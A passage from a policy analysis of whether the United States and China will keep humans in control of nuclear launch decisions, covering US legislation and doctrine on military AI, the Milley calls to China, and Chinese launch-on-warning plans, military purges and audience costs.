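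The Lima sentence covers the president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and section 1638 covers the steps after it, when officers authenticate the order and crews launch the missiles. Before the decision, when software sorts warnings and ranks options, only the 2022 posture review clearly requires a person to take part. AI is most likely to spread at this stage, and the review is the easiest of the three for a president to change.

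Later legislation has mostly dealt with other matters. The Institute for Law & AI highlights five AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defence act, none of them specifically about nuclear launch. They include a steering committee on the future of AI and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

### A ban in the Senate's defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act. The draft would forbid the military to use AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Unlike the Lima sentence, the draft names the technology and prohibits an act.

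Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023, when Democrats Ed Markey, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck proposed barring federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. A spending ban has an advantage over a policy statement because officials who knowingly violate it can face prosecution. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced a bill to keep "a human on the switch", according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*.

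The committee took most of its text from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and added large parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Its Republican majority accepted the result. Kelly contributed a requirement that systems leave commanders with "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The requirement would turn the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons into law, limiting how far the administration could loosen it. Trump had ordered a new version of that directive within 90 days of his June memorandum.

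The committee approved the bill 18 to 9, with Kelly voting against it, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). He objected to its $1.15 trillion cost and to Trump's war with Iran, which Kelly said had defied Congress. His other AI bill of 2026, which he introduced in September, would make the companies that gain most from AI pay into a fund for workers (Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

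Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from both the targeting and the launch of nuclear weapons, but the committee did not adopt the targeting ban. Its draft would still let software propose which cities or silos to strike, provided a person decided to strike them.

Some of the less dramatic provisions might help more with gradual automation. The Pentagon would have to record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, keep data on how systems chose their targets, and test whether they worked against an enemy that adapts. But the office that would supervise this testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The provisions are also only in a committee's draft, which has no effect until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

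| Rule | What it protects | Status | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human role in informing and executing the decision | Not publicly withdrawn | A new review or a presidential order |
| Biden's AI memorandum and framework, 2024 | A ban on automating nuclear weapons | Cancelled in June 2026 | Already ended |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Human action in carrying out the decision | Law, but without a penalty | A vote in Congress |
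| Senate committee draft, 2026 | A human decision to launch or detonate | Approved by the committee in June | Congress could drop it from the final act |

### Pressure to automate conventional war

The same Senate draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and proposed a new command for robotic systems. It treated nuclear launch as an exception to a policy that otherwise favours automation. Whether that exception lasts will depend partly on the habits officers form in conventional war.

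On 30 September 2026, four days after Xi left Washington, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, which should begin work by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A full combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote in a 30 November memo that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no legislation. The memo is about cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers, and none of its published details concern nuclear forces.

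A change in targeting doctrine is closer to the words Bessent used about Shenzhen. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision that foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the document adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", but also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

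The doctrine describes a possible future, so the official's statement about the present may be true. But the doctrine is hard to reconcile with Bessent's second version of the understanding, which says SI should not act autonomously in major military actions. It fits his third version, which requires only that a person take part in launching the operation. American officers therefore have a practical reason to prefer the narrowest reading, and no published text from Shenzhen rules it out.

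The administration has also resisted limits set by AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out their use in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use them in any way it considered lawful. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In his June memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable or restrict an AI system on which American forces depend.

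Hegseth has a reasonable case that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how the military fights, and a command system that a company could switch off in a war would be dangerous. The company's terms would still have added a protection for human control outside the government. Without them, human control depends on officials' restraint and whatever Congress enacts, and a requirement that uses be "lawful" rules out only what the law prohibits. For nuclear weapons, that law is currently mainly a policy statement that carries no penalty.

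Trump has both opposed restraints on AI and urged caution about it. In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, but also called it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and told his audience "we have to be careful", according to VOA. None of these remarks concerned nuclear launch. His dislike of general restraints on AI makes him unlikely to agree to detailed joint rules, but a short promise about nuclear weapons would not slow American companies.

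### Chip controls and the AI dialogue

Restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips abroad came on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. They were meant to close a gap in existing controls, which covered only direct sales, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, also has a part in the policy most likely to disrupt it. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times that his Treasury and Rubio's State Department helped draft the new measures. Bloomberg also reported divisions within the administration, but the evidence for November does not fit a split between Treasury, wanting talks, and the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, wanting restrictions.

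That may help him, since he can see a clash coming and judge what Beijing will tolerate. It also gives China an obvious way to respond if the trade truce, which runs only until 10 January 2027, collapses. China could cancel a round of AI talks, which would hurt it less than cutting off minerals that its own exporters want to sell. Bessent may want to keep the military understanding separate from competition over AI, but he cannot commit China to doing the same.

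Congress is likely to add to this pressure. Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling that they would push hard for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. Many of these Democrats also want a law to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. If they succeed on both issues, they could make the American rule firmer but the talks with China more difficult.

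Some members of Congress have wider aims. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that it should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, not to the dialogue with Beijing. But such a ban would work only if China accepted it too, and the two countries would struggle to negotiate one through a dialogue that neither trusted.

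### General Milley's calls to General Li

The most disputed American assurance to China in recent years came from General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, US intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. On 30 October Milley called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to tell him that none was coming. They spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, and Milley assured Li that the American government was stable.

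The public learned of the calls in September 2021 from *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. In their account, Milley also promised to call Li in advance if the United States was going to attack. Milley later gave Congress a milder version, saying he had told Li that tension would build before any war, that officials would be calling each other, and that he would probably call too.

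Milley testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee that month that his civilian superiors knew what he was doing. Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed him to make the October call, and eight people listened in. The Chinese had asked for the January call, and eleven people attended. He said he told Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, about it afterwards. Milley was certain that Trump did not intend to attack China and considered it his job to convey that.

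Christopher Miller, acting defence secretary in January 2021, said he had not authorised the call and described it as insubordination. Trump accused Milley of going behind his back, suggested that this was treason, and insisted that he had never thought of attacking China. Rubio, then a senator, urged Biden to dismiss Milley, but Biden kept him. In January 2025, after Trump returned to office, Hegseth withdrew Milley's security detail and ordered an inquiry into his conduct.

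The defence of Milley is strong on the main point. Military channels exist largely for calls like his. His message was true by Trump's own account, senior officials or their staffs were involved, and without reassurance a frightened Chinese leadership might have prepared to strike first.

Milley's critics have a better case on the advance warning. If a president did order an attack, an officer who warned the enemy could get Americans killed, and a general has no authority to give up a president's option of surprise. Even if Milley meant only that wars do not come without warning, Li could have taken his words as a promise to warn him. The authority behind an oral assurance can also be uncertain. Milley and Miller disagreed about whether Milley had permission to speak, so Beijing had little chance of working out whether he did.

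On the day of the second call, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, telephoned Milley to ask what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. He told her that the president alone could order a launch but needed others to carry it out. He also reviewed the launch procedures with senior officers and reminded them that he should take part in any discussion of a launch. His supporters thought this kept the process orderly, while his critics thought he was inserting himself between the president and the weapons. Both groups wanted human control but disagreed about which humans should have it, and the Lima sentence does not specify this.

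The Milley affair could discourage officers from using the planned crisis channels. An officer who called Beijing to explain that a false warning had put American bombers on alert would be doing much what Milley did, under the same defence secretary who punished Milley for it. A cautious officer would wait for written permission from the White House, and the two governments could lose the minutes the channel was supposed to save. Chinese officers leave calls unanswered for much the same reason. An order prepared in advance, authorising named officers to give a limited set of assurances, would protect both the officer and civilian control.

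### A personal understanding or a policy of both parties

Trump and Xi treat their personal relationship as the main guarantee of peace between their countries. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". On that view, whatever they agreed about military AI can last until January 2029 at the latest, when Trump must leave office, and it could fail sooner if they fall out over chips or Taiwan. Their successors would inherit no text, only Bessent's interview and the recollections of the people who were present. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity to make presidential intervention less necessary. A named office, a duty roster and a written procedure for AI incidents would help build that capacity.

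The hopeful reading is that the policy has broad American support and is more than a private arrangement between two leaders. Both Biden and Trump have reached some understanding with Xi about human control of military machines, and General Cotton repeated Biden's broader nuclear policy during Trump's second term. A Republican House and a Democratic Senate passed section 1638, and a Republican-led committee accepted an outright ban eighteen months later. Research on changes of leader also suggests that democracies tend to be fairly steady in such matters.

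But most of that support is for US policy on its own weapons. Trump has kept, or at least not publicly abandoned, a human role in nuclear decisions, but he has declined to repeat the promise Biden made to China about it. So far, mainly the American policy has carried over from one administration to the next. The evidence also covers only one change of president, with Xi in power throughout.

American politics therefore seems more likely to preserve human control over US nuclear launches than to preserve the understanding with Beijing. A new president in 2029 would face political resistance, and perhaps a legal ban, if he tried to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. He would face almost no resistance if he let the Lima sentence and the Shenzhen understanding lapse, or if he let software take over more of the warning and planning before a launch.

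Congress could require a president to notify it before weakening the human role set out in the 2022 posture review, which would make such a change harder to hide. The notice could be classified, so Beijing would not see it, but senators and their staff could object before the new system entered service.

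## How Chinese politics sustains or weakens the commitments

Whether China keeps its side of the Shenzhen understanding depends on the Communist Party, and increasingly on Xi, who leads both the Party and the armed forces. No Chinese legislator can demand the text, and no election will bring in a president who wants to undo his predecessor's work.

### Who can order a launch

China's army serves the Party, not the state. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. Political commissars still serve beside commanders to enforce that rule. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), which has a Party version and a state version with nearly the same members.

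| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The CMC directly commands the nuclear missile force | China's 2008 defence white paper | Stated policy |
| People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Lima statement | Stated policy, without a definition |
| Xi could order a strike alone | His position as chairman; no published procedure | Inference |
| The Party will refuse to automate launch because it wants to keep command | The Party's general doctrine on the army | Inference |
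| China is preparing to launch on warning | US assessments and Chinese military writing | Probable |

Outsiders do not know whether Xi would have to consult the commission or the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that runs the Party. Nor do they know who would take over if he died in an attack.

The inference about the Party's motive is reasonable, because leaders who fear an army outside their control are unlikely to let an AI system start a nuclear war. Storing most warheads apart from the missiles fits the same concern, since a rebellious missile commander would have no warheads to fire. The Party therefore has its own reason to keep the Lima promise, whatever the United States does.

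But that reason protects only the leader's authority, not human judgement in general. Software doesn't form factions or take bribes. For years the army's own press has complained of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. A leader who believes this might want machines to replace some of the people between himself and the missiles. If he did not trust his generals, he might even prefer a system that would retaliate on his instructions after his death. There is no public evidence that China is building such a system, and corrupt contractors could make it as unreliable as the officers it replaced.

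### Intelligentized warfare

China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi told the Party congress to speed up work on unmanned, intelligent forces. In what the army calls "intelligentized" warfare, AI would help find targets, plan operations and direct weapons, and the side that decided faster would have the advantage. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the American analyst Elsa Kania, describes some Chinese military writers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds and others who wanted people to keep command while machines carried out their plans.

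Those writings are mostly about conventional war, and an officer's article in a military journal is not policy. They still show the kind of pressure that could extend to nuclear command.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin made a similar argument in a September 2026 article for the official magazine *China Cyberspace*. He wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield, The Straits Times reported. He cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran as an example. *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026) adds that Chen expected the state whose algorithms found targets more accurately to gain the initiative.

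But most of the article treated AI as a danger to the Party. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen warned that hostile use of AI could "directly threaten China's political security". He was thinking of deepfakes, foreign spying and software that finds weaknesses in critical systems. Chen runs an intelligence service and has no known role in nuclear command, so his remarks are weak evidence about launch procedures. They do suggest that the leadership wants AI for its speed and fears losing control of it, and both considerations apply to a nuclear warning network.

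### Early warning counterstrike

The strongest pressure on human control in China may come from its apparent plans to launch on warning, which the Pentagon calls an "early warning counterstrike". In its latest annual assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025*, the Pentagon judges that China probably made progress towards this capability in 2024 and will keep refining it for the rest of the decade.

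Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the missile's track. In December 2024 the army fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the Department of War sees as practice for launching missiles from silos on such a warning.

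Chinese leaders would have little time to decide under the assumptions used earlier for an American president. If the incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the alert takes four minutes, sending the order and launching takes five, and getting China's missiles clear takes three. That leaves 18 minutes to check the warning, reach Xi, explain his options and let him decide. If the attack came from a submarine 15 minutes away, only three minutes would be left. China's launch times are not public and may be longer.

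Launching on warning also changes how the Party controls the weapons. Crews cannot fetch a warhead from a central store and launch it within 18 minutes of a warning, so they must keep it on the missile. Submarines also make control harder, because they carry their missiles far from Beijing and can be hard to reach. On 6 July 2026 China fired what was probably a JL-2 missile from a submarine more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The Party could rely less on keeping warheads and missiles apart and more on codes and locks that only the CMC can release, but outsiders cannot confirm how well these work.

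### No first use

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. It has repeated this pledge for 62 years, under every leader since Mao. Neither the pledge nor the Lima sentence is backed by inspections. For decades, though, there was visible evidence for the pledge, because China kept a small force with its warheads in storage, which would have been poorly suited to a surprise attack. The Lima sentence has no such evidence behind it.

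China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 repeats the pledge. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, quotes its claims that China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". The white paper came out a month before the Pentagon's assessment, so it responds to the general American charge rather than to the assessment. In December, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian rejected the assessment, saying that it distorted Chinese defence policy and served as a pretext for American military supremacy.

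The Department of War says China increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to deter the United States from joining a conventional war, for instance over Taiwan. The Department does not claim that Beijing has abandoned its no-first-use pledge, but says this aim makes the pledge harder to interpret. It also thinks China is probably pursuing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons for limited counterstrikes.

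The Chinese side's best answer comes from Zhang, who argues from Chinese-language sources that China's nuclear force has always followed its leaders' view of their main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as the main threat, and it worried that American missiles could destroy most of its small force and that missile defences could stop the rest. Since 2020 it has built some 320 silos. On this reading, the size of the build-up depends heavily on which weapons and defences the United States builds. The argument explains why China wants a force that would survive an attack, but it does less to explain why that force must fire within minutes, since hidden mobile launchers and submarines could retaliate later.

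A launch on warning can be consistent with no first use if the enemy really has launched. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the army's Academy of Military Science, says China could fire once it had confirmed an attack, even before the first explosion. But if China launched after a false alarm, it would mistakenly break its no-first-use pledge, which is its oldest nuclear promise, though not the Lima sentence.

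### From Seoul to Lima

China did not sign the Seoul blueprint in September 2024. The White House had already disclosed that China would not commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans alone, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Experts told the outlet that China had endorsed human control of powerful weapons at the United Nations but had avoided direct official statements about nuclear weapons.

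No Chinese official appears to have explained publicly why Xi accepted the Lima sentence two months later. The main reason is probably that its narrower wording left out early warning. Chinese politics may also have mattered, because a statement about who decides on nuclear use describes Xi's own authority. A delegation at a conference in Seoul was unlikely to make such a statement on his behalf, but he could make it himself at Lima. This second explanation is a guess, but it fits the caution of Chinese officials who will not answer American calls until the leadership has settled its position.

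Beijing's attachment to no first use may also have played a part. The Department of War reports that China cites that policy, along with American conduct over Taiwan, as a reason not to discuss measures against accidental nuclear war. A government that regards its own pledge as the proper solution has little interest in joining a Western text that omits it. The department says China has shown willingness to move on only one nuclear risk-reduction measure, affirming human control.

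That description is slightly too harsh, because China has an agreement with Russia to give notice of some missile launches, as the same assessment notes. The agreement shows that Beijing can accept regular nuclear notifications from a partner it trusts more than it trusts Washington.

### The purges

China's largest military purge in decades has targeted the officers who would carry out a nuclear order. It began in the summer of 2023 in the Rocket Force, which runs the land-based nuclear missiles. Xi replaced its leaders with officers from the navy and air force, apparently because he wanted outsiders. The new commander, Wang Houbin of the navy, lasted little more than two years. In October 2025 the Party expelled him with eight other senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission.

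In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff. The legislature removed both from the state commission in August. The official charges, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), were that they had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the Party and taken huge bribes for promotions. The army's newspaper also accused them of undermining Xi's authority and weakening Party leadership over the armed forces, according to *China removes 2 top generals from highest military body* (Mahmud, 2026).

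Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials* reported that the Party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsions in October, along with those of 31 other officials. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remain of the seven men who sat on the commission in 2022. Zhang Shengmin is a political officer with a Rocket Force background who led the army's anti-corruption body, according to CNA's *China probes deputy military chief Zhang Youxia, general Liu Zhenli*. The think tank CSIS counted more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026, according to The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

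Analysts disagree about why Xi is purging senior generals. In Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026), the former CIA analyst Dennis Wilder sees a campaign to remove Zhang Youxia's influence from the army. Victor Shih of the University of California, San Diego, thinks real corruption could explain some cases, because huge procurement budgets pass through the commission each year. The official charges combine both explanations, so they do not settle the question.

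They also disagree about the purge's effect. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute told the same outlet that it would probably limit preparations for a major war in the short term. The Department of War agrees that readiness may suffer for a time but thinks the army could emerge more capable. It also reports that China produced warheads more slowly in 2024 but was still expanding its nuclear force. In April 2026 James Adams, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the readiness of China's nuclear forces was rising, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency.

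The purge probably strengthens human control in the narrow sense of who gives the order, since it leaves Xi with almost no rivals in the chain of command. Its effect on the quality of his decision is more worrying. In March 2024 He Weidong complained to military delegates about poor equipment and false reports to the commission's leaders, and nineteen months later the Party expelled him. Officers who saw this have good reason to tell their superiors what they want to hear.

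In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, told his superiors without proof that the new Soviet satellites had given a false warning of a missile attack. A Chinese duty officer in the same position would be safer passing the alarm upwards, because calling it false would mean contradicting an expensive system that the leadership had approved, at a time when investigators are looking for disloyalty.

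The purge has also removed men whom American officials knew. Zhang Youxia received Jake Sullivan in Beijing in August 2024, three months before Lima. Liu Zhenli held the December 2023 video call with America's top general. Their successors may be less willing to take a call, particularly if investigators treat foreign contacts as suspicious, though none appear in the published charges. The damage to working-level contact seems limited so far. The two armed forces held their November crisis-communication meeting only days after the Central Committee confirmed the expulsions.

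### Do Chinese leaders pay for broken promises?

Chinese citizens judge their government's foreign promises, even though Xi does not face voters. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested this with two survey experiments on Chinese internet users, published in 2019 as *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*. Respondents read about territorial and maritime disputes, and disapproved more of inaction when the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. Vague tough talk raised approval even when the government took no action. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success.

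Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen studied a situation closer to the Lima case in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Costs in an Authoritarian Regime* (2021). In their two experiments in China, respondents disapproved of leaders who made either empty threats or empty commitments, mainly because they thought such behavior hurt the country's reputation.

These results are some evidence that a Chinese leader would lose approval by openly renouncing human control, but only weak evidence that this would harm him politically. Respondents may hide their real opinions, and the public has no direct way to remove a leader it disapproves of. Participants also learned of the broken promise from the experiments, whereas in a real case the government would decide whether the public heard of it.

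Senior officials matter more than the public in such a system. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks argues that dictators can make credible threats when other members of the elite are able to punish them for backing down. Her argument does not apply to regimes in which one man controls the security services and everyone's career. China under Jiang or Hu fitted her description fairly well, because other leaders could constrain them. China under Xi fits it badly, because the Central Military Commission has only two members and he is its chairman. If Xi decided to let a machine launch nuclear missiles, few people could stop him, and fewer would dare to cite the commitment he made in Lima.

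### What the state media repeat

Beijing can make a promise politically harder to break by publicising it, or easier to break by no longer mentioning it. It has handled protests in a similar way, and public anger limited the leaders' room to compromise only when they let people show it. In 1999 the authorities let crowds throw stones at the American embassy after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but in 2001 they kept students off the streets after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided.

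China publicised the Lima sentence, but its account of Shenzhen contained no promise about military decisions. Chinese newspaper readers would therefore have no reason to think the army had accepted a new limit in November 2026, and nobody would have to explain to them why the army had ignored one.

State media could also turn against the commitment to human control over nuclear use. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Global Times described a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for slower AI development as a "Cold War" manual aimed at China. The suspicion had some basis, because Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls on China. If Beijing ever wanted to drop the nuclear commitment, editors could present that too as an American device to hold China back, but they would have to explain away Xi's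 own words, which foreign governments have on record.

Those words are useful inside the Chinese system. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the key to keeping up positive momentum in relations was to implement "the consensus reached by the two heads of state", Global Times reported. Officials use that phrase to justify meetings and budgets, because few colleagues will openly oppose something the leader has approved. An arms-control diplomat who objected to an automated launch system could cite the Lima affirmation as part of that consensus. But the affirmation dates from 2024, and opponents could point to Xi's later statements about building an intelligent army. The diplomat's case would be much stronger if Xi repeated the affirmation, for example at the Party congress due in late 2027, where Xi is widely expected to seek a fourth term.
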